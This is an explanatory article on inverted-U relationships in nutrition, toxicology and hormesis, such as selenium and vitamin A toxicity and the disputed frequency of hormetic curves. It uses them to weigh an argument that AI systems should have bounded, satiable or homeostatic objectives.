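# Inverted-U relationships in biology and psychology as evidence for bounded objectives

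## What is an inverted U, and what has been argued from it?

An inverted U is a relationship in which one quantity rises with another up to an optimum and then falls. For example, a person who drinks too little water becomes dehydrated, and a person who drinks many litres in a few hours can dilute the sodium in their blood to a dangerous level. Health is best somewhere in between, so a graph of health against water intake looks like an upside-down U. Biologists and psychologists have reported similar curves for nutrients, low doses of some poisons, mental arousal and personality traits. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson thought that everything good for a living thing follows this pattern. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, now use the pattern to argue that AI systems should have goals that an agent can satisfy or overshoot,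 rather than goals of which more is always better.

### Three shapes

In a monotone relationship, more of X always means more of Y, or always means less. A saturating curve rises more and more slowly and levels off without falling. An inverted U rises to a peak and then falls. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

| Amount of X | Straight line: 2x | Saturating: 10(1 − 2⁻ˣ) | Inverted U: 9 − (x − 3)² |
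|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.7 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 9.8 | 0 |

The saturating curve is monotone too, since it never turns down, but it is easy to confuse with an inverted U. Between 0 and 3 units of X, the last two columns never differ by more than half a unit, so an experimenter with slightly noisy measurements who stopped at 3 could not tell which curve had produced the data. At 6 units, the saturating curve is near its ceiling and the inverted U is back at zero. Likewise, any dose-response curve, which plots a substance's effect against the amount given, can show harm from excess only if somebody has tested doses well past the best one.

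### Bateson's claim

Bateson (1979), in *Mind and Nature*, turned cases like water into a general rule. The second chapter lists elementary ideas that he believed schools had failed to teach, including "There are no monotone 'values' in biology". He defines a monotone value as one that only increases or only decreases, and says that nothing an organism finds good is monotone, including food, temperature, conditions of life, entertainment and sex. Each has an optimum quantity. An organism that gets less is deprived, and "Above that quantity, the variable becomes toxic." His physiological examples are calcium and oxygen. He extends the rule to relationships, which he says are dull without any conflict and toxic with too much of it, and adds that people can have too much psychotherapy.

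Bateson gives examples but no data. Calcium and oxygen do have toxic doses, but he only asserts the same of entertainment, and for the components of relationships he writes "probably all". He also doesn't discuss saturating curves. A good whose benefit levels off without becoming harmful counts as monotone under his definition, so one such good would disprove the rule, even if people had little reason to accumulate more of it.

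Bateson makes an exception for money, which he says is "always transitively valued" because more of it is supposedly always better than less, so that $1,001 is preferable to $1,000. He uses "transitively" loosely. The dollar example illustrates monotonicity, while transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, a condition that someone with an ideal intake of calcium can meet too. He then qualifies the exception, saying that money may also turn out to be toxic past some point if we consider its effects on the people who own it. That is a question for research on income and well-being. His main target is what he calls the philosophy of money, the set of assumptions under which more money is always better. He calls this philosophy antibiological, but adds that living things seem able to learn it.

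The next section of Bateson's chapter, on size, suggests one reason why optima might be common. Bateson tells a fable about a geneticist who creates a cart horse twice as long, high and thick as a normal Clydesdale. The horse weighs eight times as much (2³), but its skin area and the cross-section of its windpipe are only four times as large (2²). It cannot stand without a crane, it pants constantly, and its keepers have to hose it down to stop it from overheating. The horse's size has an optimum because weight grows faster than area. The same reasoning applies to any good whose drawbacks eventually outweigh its benefits, but it does not establish that all goods are like that.

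An earlier form of the claim appears in an essay in Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). He compares Balinese society with John von Neumann's games, whose players all pursue a single linear scale of value such as money. Bateson objects that mammals are different, because no amount of calcium makes up for a lack of vitamins, and no amino acid can replace oxygen. An animal needs enough of each, but too much can do as much damage as too little. He found something similar in Balinese economic life. Most people saved only until they could afford a large ceremony, and a village would not sell an animal from its herd for less than it had paid, a rule that set a minimum price but did not require getting the highest one.

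The point mattered to Bateson because he thought civilisations perish by using up their room to adjust, most likely when they act to maximise single variables. He drew on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea that each variable in a living system has an upper and a lower limit of tolerance, and that a variable held at its limit leaves the variables linked to it less room to change. If every biological good has an optimum, anyone who maximises one without regard to the others will eventually damage the system that supplies it.

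### Kinds of objective

Bateson's rule concerns what helps or harms an organism. To apply it to machines, we first need to define an objective, which is the quantity or condition that an agent's designers built or trained it to bring about. Researchers often write an objective as a utility or reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. People who describe an AI system's goals as "limited" may mean any of several different functions.

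An objective has diminishing returns if each additional unit adds less value than the one before. Mathematicians call such a value function concave. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to value resources in this way, gives the example of an agent that prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but the agent values the second $50 less than the first. Diminishing returns do not imply an upper limit on value, since a logarithmic function grows more and more slowly but eventually exceeds any given level.

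The value of a bounded objective cannot exceed some finite maximum, whatever the agent does. Forethought recommends the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how fast the curve flattens. With α at 0.01, $100 yields a value of 0.63, $500 yields 0.993, and no amount yields more than 1. The function keeps rising with wealth, so a billion dollars is still better than a million, but by an amount too small to matter. An objective can therefore be bounded without penalizing excess, which makes it a saturating curve rather than an inverted U.

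Boundedness also doesn't determine how much the agent will want. If α is 0.000001, a value Forethought also considers, $500 brings the agent almost nothing and it needs about $5 million to reach 0.993. A ceiling alone therefore doesn't make a goal satiable. A goal is satiable if an attainable amount meets it fully or almost fully, after which more adds little or nothing. Joseph Raz draws a related distinction in moral philosophy. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, explains that for Raz one can completely meet a satiable principle, such as making people happy, but can always satisfy an insatiable one, such as maximising pleasure, to a higher degree. Edward objects to Raz using the example of a lifeguard who has reason to save five drowning people but can reach only three. The lifeguard's goal has a clear finishing point that is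 out of reach, which is why the definition used here requires an attainable amount.

A homeostatic objective goes further and counts both too little and too much as a loss. The name comes from homeostasis, the regulation by which a body holds its temperature or its water content near a target. The AI safety researcher Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, uses the negative squared distance from the target, with a weight for each of several needs:

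U = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − targetᵢ)²

With one need, a weight of 1 and a target of 100, the agent loses 100 points at either 90 or 110, and 10,000 at 200. The best possible score is zero, so the objective is bounded in the sense above, but the score has no lower limit. Other designs use a preferred range instead of a single target. In the *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), each internal variable, such as available energy or heat load, has its own range, and the agent incurs a penalty when the variable leaves it.

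| Objective | Value function | At 50 | At 100 | At 200 | Finite maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w | 50 | 100 | 200 | No |
| Diminishing returns, no ceiling | ln(1 + w) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 | No |
| Bounded and saturating | 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Yes, never quite reached |
| Satiable, with a hard cap | w up to 100, then flat | 50 | 100 | 100 | Yes, from 100 upwards |
| Homeostatic | −(w − 100)² | −2,500 | 0 | −10,000 | Yes, at 100 only |

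In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, a standard way to build a homeostatic objective goes back to work by Keramati and Gutkin in 2011. As *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes it, the agent has a drive, meaning the mismatch between its present internal state and a stable one, and it acts to reduce that drive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) points out that if the reward at each step is the fall in the drive, the rewards over an episode add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Suppose thirst begins at 10. The agent drinks until it falls to 4 and earns 6 points, loses 3 points when a hot afternoon raises it to 7, and earns 7 more by drinking until it reaches zero. The total is 10, the same as the starting thirst, so the agent gains nothing overall by making itself thirsty in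 order to drink again.

A homeostatic agent still maximises a function, but the function has a different shape from the usual kind of agent's. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) contrasts an agent that minimises deviations from its set point with one that maximises external reward, but minimising a deviation is the same as maximising its negative. Keramati and Gutkin designed their reward signal so that an ordinary reward-maximising method could solve the homeostatic problem. Even Bateson allowed that the Balinese might be maximising something, which he called stability.

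### From biology to AI

The argument from inverted Us to the design of AI systems has four steps:

1. Biological and psychological goods generally have optima.
2. So what humans value, or what works in living agents, is bounded.
3. So AI systems should have bounded goals.
4. Such goals would make AI systems safer.

In a 2025 essay, Pihlakas comes close to this form of the argument, claiming that excess is harmful for "most or even all biological objectives" and that homeostatic goals would be safer and would reflect human needs more accurately.

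Step 1 is an empirical claim about what happens at high doses. The relevant evidence includes the toxicology of nutrients, experiments on arousal and performance, and studies of whether people with extreme levels of a good trait do worse than people with moderate levels. It also includes research on hormesis, a pattern in which a low dose of a substance stimulates or benefits an organism and a high dose inhibits or harms it. A good whose value levels off would contradict Bateson but not step 2, because its value is still bounded. If a good kept adding value without limit, it would contradict both.

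Dose-response data cannot settle step 2 by themselves. People want water for what it brings about, so an optimum for water may reveal little about health or happiness, which people may want for their own sake. The step could also support a conclusion about AI in two ways. If human values are bounded, an AI system that treats them as unbounded is wrong about what the people it serves value. If bounded goals are merely what works in living agents, biology offers a precedent for engineering AI, which is stronger the more closely artificial agents resemble organisms.

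The relevant evidence for step 3 is the range of tasks that people want AI systems to do. Some tasks have a natural stopping point, but others, such as running a profitable business, do not obviously have one. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of test environments that pairs homeostasis with bounded and biological objectives, and diminishing returns with unbounded, instrumental and business objectives.

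Step 4 needs no support from biology, because whether bounded goals could make AI systems safer does not depend on whether Bateson was right about calcium or anything else. Evidence on this question can come from theory and from experiment. Given a bounded utility function, one can work out which actions an ideally rational agent would choose, including whether it would accept a modest payment over a risky attempt to seize power. Among the experiments, Pihlakas's eight main environments are designed to expose failures such as maximising a homeostatic objective without limit or exhausting a shared resource. *Satisfied, Not Solving* examines whether a reward based on relieving a drive stays tied to its intended task when a standard learning algorithm pursues it.

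## Why do nutrients become toxic, and do all of them?

Nutrients are the best evidence for Bateson's rule. By definition, an organism suffers without an essential nutrient, and doctors and toxicologists have seen most of these substances do harm in excess as well. The general pattern is named after Gabriel Bertrand, the French biochemist who introduced the concept of trace elements. Under Bertrand's rule, an organism does better as its intake of a nutrient rises from zero, about equally well over some range, and then worse as the excess becomes toxic. The curve is an inverted U with a flat top. Appetite may follow the same curve. *Behavioural regulation of mineral salt intake in honeybees* takes the rule to imply that a mineral attracts animals more strongly as its concentration rises towards the plateau, and that they reject food containing much more of it.

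In Bertrand's day, botanists classed elements as nutritive, indifferent or toxic, and counted copper and boron as toxic. Both turned out to be essential to plants in small amounts. Magnesium sulphate, an ordinary plant nutrient, poisoned most seedlings at low concentrations when it was the only salt in the water, but did less harm when experimenters added other nutrients. Maret (2022), in *The quintessence of metallomics*, concludes that no element is essential or toxic in itself, because its effect depends on its concentration in the organism.

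### Recommended intakes and upper levels

Selenium shows all three stages in people. *Selenium*, a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health's Office of Dietary Supplements, gives a recommended intake of 55 micrograms a day for most adults. In parts of China where the soil contains little selenium, adults once got 10 micrograms a day or less, and some people developed Keshan disease, a disorder of the heart muscle. At least 20 micrograms a day protects adults from it. Researchers do not know exactly what causes the disease, but a review of 41 studies found that selenium supplements cut the risk by 86%.

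The body builds selenium into 25 proteins. Research suggests that the benefit plateaus once people have enough, when a supplement no longer raises the level or activity of the two main selenium proteins in their blood. The surplus leaves mostly in the urine, and at higher intakes also through the lungs, so one of the first signs of excess is garlic-smelling breath. People who take in too much for long enough develop selenosis. Their nails become brittle and their hair falls out, and some have nausea, rashes or nerve problems. In 2008, a liquid supplement that contained 200 times the labelled amount made 201 people ill.

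Regulators set a tolerable upper intake level to guard against excess. In *Statement on the derivation of Health‐Based Guidance Values (HBGVs) for regulated products*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), More, Bampidis and colleagues (2021) define it as the highest long-term daily intake from all sources that experts judge unlikely to harm people. The Institute of Medicine's *Dietary Reference Intakes for Vitamin C, Vitamin E, Selenium, and Carotenoids* (2000) set the US level for selenium at 400 micrograms a day, based on the risk of selenosis. EFSA chose 255 micrograms in 2023, after reviewing the evidence on hair loss. One Brazil nut contains roughly 68 to 91 micrograms, so three or four a day would exceed the European limit and five or six the American one.

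Vitamin A has a narrower margin. The National Academies, which set intake levels for the United States, recommend 900 micrograms a day for men and 700 for women, with an upper level of 3,000 for both. People who get too little can go blind, while too much can damage the liver and, during pregnancy, cause birth defects. The upper level applies only to preformed vitamin A, which comes from animal foods and most supplements, and not to the vitamin A the body makes from carotenoids, the pigments in carrots and other plants.

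Too little iodine can cause goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, and so can too much. Kaspari (2021), in *The Invisible Hand of the Periodic Table*, recounts that in 1917 many US Army recruits could not button their collars because a lack of iodine had given them goitres. After the country began adding iodine to table salt, the districts that had reported the most goitres showed the largest gains in Army intelligence tests, about one standard deviation.

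The table gives US figures for adults.

| Nutrient | Recommended per day | Upper level | Ratio | Harm from too little | Harm from too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (women 19–50) | 18 mg | 45 mg | 2.5 | Anaemia | Stomach upset; organ damage at high doses |
| Vitamin A (men) | 900 µg | 3,000 µg | 3.3 | Blindness | Liver damage |
| Selenium | 55 µg | 400 µg | 7.3 | Keshan disease | Loss of hair and nails |
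| Iodine | 150 µg | 1,100 µg | 7.3 | Goitre | Goitre, underactive thyroid |
| Vitamin C (men) | 90 mg | 2,000 mg | 22 | Scurvy | Diarrhoea |
| Vitamin B12 | 2.4 µg | None set | – | Anaemia, nerve damage | None established |

The ratios are only a rough guide to the width of the plateau, and they usually understate it. A recommended intake is meant to cover 97 to 98% of healthy people, so most people need less, and regulators usually set the upper level some way below the lowest dose known to do harm. The harms also differ in severity. Diarrhoea from vitamin C, for example, can be relieved by stopping the vitamin.

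### How excess does harm

The property that makes a nutrient useful often also makes it dangerous. Iron, copper and manganese easily gain and lose electrons, which is why many enzymes depend on them. The same chemistry allows unbound metal ions to produce reactive forms of oxygen that damage cells. Excess iron causes a kind of cell death called ferroptosis. Maret describes a separate process in which copper kills cells by binding to proteins in the pathway that releases much of their energy.

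An inverted U can also arise in a single enzyme, without any damage. An enzyme binds a molecule, called its substrate, and converts it into something else. In the simplest case, the reaction speeds up as the substrate's concentration S rises, and levels off at a maximum rate Vmax when nearly every enzyme molecule is occupied. But some enzymes can bind a second substrate molecule, and in the simplest model they stop working while holding two. Biochemists call this substrate inhibition. The enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells, is a textbook example.

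Two constants describe the process. At concentration Km, as many enzyme molecules are empty as hold one substrate molecule. At concentration Ki, as many hold one as hold two. For every empty enzyme molecule there are then S/Km working ones and S²/(Km·Ki) blocked ones. The reaction rate v is Vmax times the share that are working, which simplifies to:

v = Vmax·S / (Km + S + S²/Ki)

At low concentrations the S² term is negligible and the curve looks like an ordinary saturating one. At high concentrations that term dominates and the rate falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at S = √(Km·Ki), the concentration at which there are as many blocked enzyme molecules as empty ones. With Km = 1 and Ki = 100, the peak is at S = 10:

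| S | Empty : working : blocked | Rate as a share of Vmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 : 0.1 : 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 : 1 : 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 : 10 : 1 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 : 100 : 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 : 1,000 : 10,000 | 0.09 |

If Ki is a million instead of 100, the peak moves to S = 1,000, and the rate at S = 100 is already 99% of Vmax. The formula shows that a second binding site on one molecule is enough to turn a saturating curve into an inverted U. It does not explain selenosis or liver damage, and whether a slower reaction hurts the organism depends on what the reaction is for.

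### Animals on over-rich food

Too much phosphorus in food can slow animals' growth, although ecologists long assumed that surplus nutrients were harmless because animals can excrete what they do not need. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Boersma and Elser, 2006) collects experiments that compared the growth of animals raised on food with different levels of phosphorus. Shrimp, abalone, whitefish and water fleas all grew more slowly on the food richest in phosphorus than on food with less, and performance normally peaked when phosphorus made up about 1% of the food's dry mass. Mayfly larvae grew less at 3.5% than at 1%. Water fleas are estimated to stop being short of phosphorus at 0.43%.

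The snail study is the most convincing because it tested an explanation for two conflicting results. The snails graze on stromatolites, rocky mounds that microbes build up in layers. When researchers enriched the stromatolites moderately with phosphorus, the snails did better, but in a second experiment with stronger enrichment, they did worse. An inverted U would explain both results, so the researchers then tested a range of phosphorus levels. Growth, survival and total production were all highest at intermediate levels. Ecologists have since named the general idea the "stoichiometric knife-edge", after stoichiometry, the study of the balance of chemical elements.

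Boersma and Elser looked for cases in which growth declined, so their collection cannot show how common decline is. They report that in fish-farming and agricultural studies, growth often levels off instead of declining, at 0.5% to 1% phosphorus. Most ecological experiments had compared only two phosphorus levels, too few to reveal a peak. Some of the declines may also be artefacts, because experimenters often added the phosphorus as a potassium salt, so the food with the most phosphorus also contained the most potassium. Other researchers dispute whether this mattered.

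Excess phosphorus may slow water fleas' growth by making them eat too little, rather than by poisoning them. They eat more when their food is low in phosphorus, which helps them get enough of a nutrient that is usually scarce. On phosphorus-rich food they eat less, and the researchers' data suggest that they cut back so far that they run short of energy even with plenty of food around them. On this account, a feeding rule that suits ordinary conditions fails in unusual ones. Boersma and Elser therefore expect plant-eaters, whose food is usually low in phosphorus, to cope worse with an excess than predators do.

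For protein and carbohydrate, the right amount of one depends on the other. Raubenheimer and Simpson (1997), in *Integrative models of nutrient balancing*, plot an animal's intake of each nutrient on its own axis and mark an "intake target", the amount of each that the animal needs over a given time. They applied the method to insects, chickens and rats. Suppose an insect's target is 10 milligrams of protein and 20 of carbohydrate, but its only food contains four times as much carbohydrate as protein. If it eats until it has enough protein, it takes in 40 milligrams of carbohydrate, twice its target. If it stops at 20 milligrams of carbohydrate, it gets only half the protein it needs.

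It is hard to test whether excess itself does harm, because animals resist overeating. In 2005 the same research group succeeded in testing this in caterpillars of the moth *Spodoptera littoralis*, and found that eating too much carbohydrate raised their death rate. This extended Bertrand's rule from trace nutrients to a main source of energy. By contrast, *Plant carbohydrate content limits performance and lipid accumulation of an outbreaking herbivore* reports that young South American locusts survived better as the ratio of carbohydrate to protein in their artificial food rose, with no reported downturn. But an insect could not grow on a diet with no protein, so the curve must turn down at some higher ratio, beyond the range relevant to a marching locust.

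The position of the peak also depends on which outcome is measured, so an "optimum" for protein means little unless the outcome is specified. *Macronutrient balance and lifespan* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who gave mated female fruit flies unlimited access to one of 28 mixtures of yeast and sugar and recorded each fly's protein and carbohydrate intake. The flies lived longest on a protein-to-carbohydrate ratio of about 1:16, but laid the most eggs over their lifetimes at about 1:4.

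### A supplement trial in people

An American trial gave 1,312 people with a history of skin cancer either 200 micrograms of selenium a day or a placebo. The supplement did not stop skin cancers from returning, but the men who took it had 49% less prostate cancer. The effect was strongest in men who started with the least selenium in their blood, and absent in those who started with the most. The researchers had not set out to study prostate cancer, so they needed a further trial to check the result, and it became one of the largest supplement trials.

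That trial, SELECT, enrolled 35,533 men aged 50 or over and tested the same dose of selenium, with or without vitamin E. The organisers stopped it after five and a half years because selenium was not preventing prostate cancer. Researchers then used the men's toenails to estimate their selenium levels before the trial. According to the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements, the supplement had no effect on prostate cancer in men who had started with low levels, but it increased the risk of high-grade (more aggressive) prostate cancer in men who had started with levels in roughly the top 40%.

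The average American man gets about 132 micrograms of selenium a day from food and drink. Another 200 micrograms would bring him to about 330, which is below the US upper level of 400 but above the European level of 255. An intake can therefore be within an official limit and still harm some people.

The evidence that selenium supplements benefit men short of selenium is weak, so the two trials give only weak support for an inverted U. SELECT found no benefit in men with low selenium, and a 2018 review of ten randomised trials concluded with high certainty that supplements have little or no effect on the risk of prostate cancer. The evidence that supplements harm men who already had plenty of selenium comes from a subgroup, so it is less secure than the trial's main result. For this disease and this range of intakes, the data fit a flat line that turns downwards at the high end.

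Ecologists have also found that the effect of an extra dose depends on the starting point. Kaspari reports that when researchers added salt to plots in the Amazon, where salt is scarce, wood rotted twice as fast and termite density rose 20-fold. In a forest in Panama that already had plenty, the same treatment slowed decomposition. An average over the two forests might have shown little effect.

### Nutrients without an upper level

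Vitamin B12 is the clearest candidate for a nutrient that doesn't become toxic. Adults need 2.4 micrograms a day, and US authorities have set no upper limit, although shops sell tablets containing 1,000 micrograms, more than 400 times the recommended intake. The gut's main system for absorbing B12 takes up only a few micrograms at a time, and only about 1% of a very large dose gets through by other routes. Doctors bypass the gut when they treat cyanide poisoning with an infusion of 5 grams of hydroxocobalamin, a form of B12, which is about two million times the daily requirement. The infusion turns the patient's skin and urine red and can temporarily raise blood pressure.

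Even B12 has unwanted effects at an extreme enough dose, but when people take it by mouth, the benefit levels off and, as far as anyone has found, stays level. At oral doses, then, B12 is a saturating good, which Bateson's definition counts as monotone. His rule holds for B12 only if it covers doses that no organism would ever encounter, and then it has little to do with what is good for living things in practice.

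The choice of equation can also determine whether a nutrient looks like an exception. Ecologists often model growth with the Droop equation, g = gₘ(1 − q/Q), where gₘ is the maximum growth rate, q is the minimum amount of the nutrient that keeps a cell alive and Q is the amount the cell contains. Growth is zero at the minimum, half the maximum at twice the minimum and 90% of the maximum at ten times the minimum. It never falls, however large Q becomes, so anyone who uses the equation assumes that the nutrient is never toxic. A quadratic curve has the opposite fault, because it has no plateau. *Nutritional quality modulates trait variability* reported that every measured trait followed a quadratic curve with an optimum, but such a curve cannot distinguish a sharp peak from a broad, flat top.

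A missing upper level can mean that people have taken large doses without apparent harm, or that nobody has collected the data. A company that wants approval for a new food additive must usually submit toxicity studies, such as a 90-day test in rats. More and colleagues explain that few such systematic data exist for nutrients, so experts must rely on published research and judge which harms are real. B12 has no upper level because decades of high doses have revealed so little harm. The US tables give no upper level for arsenic either, but that is because suitable data are lacking.

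## How common is hormesis?

Bertrand's rule concerns substances that an organism needs. Toxicologists have reported similar curves for things it does not need, such as disinfectants, cadmium and radiation. In this pattern, called hormesis, a low dose may make the organism grow faster or live longer, while a high dose does the opposite. If the measured outcome is harmful, such as the number of tumours, the curve is shaped like a U or a J instead.

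The German pharmacologist Hugo Schulz observed in the 1880s that many poisons speed up the metabolism of yeast at low concentrations. Calabrese (2014), in *Hormesis*, recounts that Schulz thought this explained homeopathy, and that this claim turned other doctors against the finding for decades. Chester Southam and John Ehrlich coined the word "hormesis" in 1943 after they saw red cedar extracts have the same effect on fungi. Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has led the revival of the idea since the 1990s. In a commentary in *Nature*, Calabrese and Baldwin (2003) wrote that the hormetic model "is the rule" rather than an exception to it.

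### Three models of low doses

Regulators have mostly relied on two other models. In the threshold model, a substance has no effect below some threshold dose and does increasing harm above it. In the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which regulators use for radiation and many carcinogens, harm is proportional to dose down to zero. The invented figures below show an organism's growth under each model, as a percentage of growth in an untreated control group.

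| Dose | Linear no-threshold | Threshold | Hormetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 130 |
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 115 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 89 | 88 |
| 40 | 60 | 66 | 65 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An experimenter who tested only the three highest doses could not tell the threshold curve from the hormetic one. Calabrese points out that safety tests typically use just three high doses, so they would miss hormesis even if it were universal.

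Toxicologists estimate the threshold with the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in an experiment at which they detect no harmful difference from the control group. With precise enough measurements, the NOAEL in the table would be 10 under both the threshold and hormetic models. The NOAEL depends on the experiment as well as the substance, because toxicologists can miss a harm in a small study that they would detect in a larger one.

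### Why a poison might help

Hormesis is usually explained as overcompensation. A mild stress upsets the organism's internal balance, and the organism's repairs overshoot, leaving it better protected than before. *Molecular insights into diverse heat hormesis regimens in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a 2026 review of research on a millimetre-long worm, describes how mild heat activates protective mechanisms that help the animal survive more severe stress later. Adapting to one kind of stress can also protect against others. Some treatments lengthen the worms' lives or keep them healthy for longer, but these benefits do not always occur together.

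A hormetic curve does not prove that repair has taken place. Calabrese also recognises direct stimulation, in which the organism responds without first being damaged. For instance, a drug can act on two types of receptor with opposite effects, and the balance between these effects may change with the dose.

Whatever the cause, the stimulation is small, usually peaking only 30 to 60% above the control group. Calabrese gives this figure, and *Hormesis*, a 2026 review of experiments with aloe vera extracts, repeats it. The stimulating doses typically extend 10- to 20-fold below the toxic threshold. Calabrese acknowledges that such a modest effect is hard to prove and replicate. Doing so requires more doses, larger groups of animals and, because an overshoot appears only after the initial damage, repeated measurements over time.

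### From 20,285 articles to 37%

The best-known estimate comes from *The frequency of U-shaped dose responses in the toxicological literature* (Calabrese and Baldwin, 2001). Calabrese and Baldwin screened 20,285 articles from three journals for experiments capable of revealing hormesis. To qualify, an experiment needed a control group, an outcome that could move in either direction, at least two doses below the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) and at least one higher dose that did harm. The 195 qualifying articles contained 668 dose-response curves, of which they classed 245, or 37%, as hormetic.

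A curve had to meet one of three criteria, which Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, set out in detail:

- **Significance:** at least one dose at or below the NOAEL produced a statistically significant stimulation.
- **No overlap:** the article reported only averages and their spread, and the range for at least one low dose did not overlap with the range for the control group.
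- **The 10% rule:** at least three doses at or below the NOAEL produced responses of 110% of control or more, whether or not the difference was significant. For U-shaped curves the limit was 90% or less.

Mushak (2009), in *Ad hoc and Fast Forward*, accepted only the significance criterion, which 74 of the 668 curves (11%) met. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis*, replied that 668 was the wrong denominator, because the original researchers had run significance tests on only 213 of the curves. The other 455 could not have met the criterion, whatever the substance did. Of the 213 tested curves, 35% passed, which is close to the original figure.

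Mushak answered that the right denominator depends on the question. He explained in Mushak (2010), *Hormesis*, that his question was how many of all 668 candidates met each standard. Calabrese (2010), in *Hormesis*, compared this to marking a student who took only the mathematics part of an exam as if they had answered every question in the other parts wrongly. Calabrese is right that 11% is a poor estimate of how common hormesis is. It is better understood as the proportion of candidates with statistical proof.

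| Count | Share | Assumption if used as a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 245 of 668 | 37% | All three criteria pick out real stimulation |
| 74 of 668 | 11% | No untested curve was hormetic |
| 74 of 213 | 35% | Tested curves resemble untested ones, and few passed by chance |

All three figures describe a small and unusual sample. The 245 hormetic curves came from 86 articles, or 0.4% of those screened, and nobody knows how often the other experiments would have shown hormesis if they had tested more low doses. The curves are also clustered. One of the journals, *Environmental Pollution*, supplied 251 curves, 116 of them from five articles. Mushak suspected that a few teams had tested one substance after another by the same method. Calabrese found no duplicated data and said that about 95% of the articles came from teams with only one publication in the database. But a single article can contain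 dozens of curves, so the 668 curves provide less evidence than 668 independent experiments would.

An older survey by J. Michael Davis and David Svendsgaard, which covered a broader range of journals, found hormetic curves in 12 to 24% of cases. Mushak cites this result in support of a lower figure.

### Chance and noisy controls

Some of these curves would look hormetic even if the substances did nothing at low doses. A conventional test gives a false positive 5% of the time, or 2.5% in the stimulating direction. If each of the 213 tested curves had three independent low doses, about 7% of them, or 16 curves, would pass by chance, but 74 did. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the original researchers ran their tests properly and did not publish mainly surprising results.

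The statistician Kenny Crump proposed a much stricter standard. Keeping the chance of even one false positive among 100 curves to at most 5% requires a threshold of p = 0.0005 for each curve. Calabrese objected that such corrections are for repeated tests on the same data, whereas the database combines unrelated experiments. Crump's standard would be appropriate for proving that a particular curve is hormetic, but estimating how common hormesis is only requires subtracting the expected number of false positives.

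Random variation can satisfy the 10% rule more easily. Thayer and colleagues note that a fall from 20 tumours in 100 animals to 18 counts as a 10% change, though chance could easily produce a difference of two animals. The rule requires three such results, but experimenters compare all three doses with the same control group, so if that group happens to do badly, every dose looks stimulating. If a substance has no effect and each group's average has a standard error of 10%, all three doses would reach 110% of control in about 8% of experiments, roughly five times as often as if each dose had its own control group.

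Calabrese argued that the 10% rule is the strictest criterion. Among 75 curves that met one of the other criteria and had at least three responses below the NOAEL, only 38 also met the 10% rule. But this shows only that the rule rejects many curves that the other criteria accept. Measuring how often it produces false positives would require applying it to substances known to have no effect.

Calabrese and Baldwin also claimed in 2003 that hormesis is more common than the threshold pattern. They counted nearly 1,800 doses below the NOAEL and found 2.5 responses above the control value for every one at or below it, whereas a threshold model predicts about equal numbers. Mushak relays a calculation that undermines the claim. It assumes that low doses on a hormetic curve always produce responses above control, while those on a threshold curve produce responses on either side at random. If half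 of all curves were hormetic and half were threshold curves, three quarters of the responses would be above control, a ratio of 3 to 1. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 means that about 43% of curves are hormetic, a large share but less than half.

### Weight gain in rodents and growth in yeast

Another dispute concerns data from the US National Toxicology Program, which tests chemicals on mice and rats. Calabrese and Baldwin looked at 409 dose-response curves for weight gain and found evidence of hormesis in 128, or 31%. They graded the evidence as low in 98 cases, low to moderate in 21, moderate in 6, moderate to high in 2 and high in 1. Mushak argued that only the top two grades should count, and gave the result as 2.3%, which is 3 of the 128 cases.

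The 31% and the 2.3% have different denominators. The 2.3% is 3 out of the 128 curves already classed as hormetic, while 3 out of all 409 curves is 0.7%, a figure Mushak had given earlier. Including the curves with moderate evidence would raise that to 9 out of 409, or 2.2%. Most of the 31% therefore depends on whether curves with "low" evidence should count as hormetic.

Calabrese replied that weak evidence is still evidence, and that the programme had used high doses that were unlikely to reveal hormesis. He also graded the 245 hormetic curves from the journals on the same scale and rated the evidence low for 53% of them. The share was similar, at 57%, in his general hormesis database of 5,632 dose responses, and he concluded that the two collections had been assembled with similar rigour. But the share in the rodent data was higher, at 77%, and more than half of the curves behind the 37%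 figure had only weak support, which is a reason to doubt it. In the rodent data, 48% of the experiments on mice showed hormesis, compared with only 14% of those on rats. That gap would be surprising if hormesis were as independent of species as Calabrese says.

The largest dataset comes from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which tested 2,189 possible cancer drugs on 13 strains of yeast. The tests produced 56,914 dose-response studies with five doses each. In 2006, Calabrese and colleagues reported that hormetic patterns were about four times as common as chance would predict. But the NCI had kept only summaries of the data, so nobody could check directly how its scientists had processed the control samples. In a 2007 letter, Crump described two methods they might have used and showed that at least one could produce hormesis-like responses where there was no hormesis.

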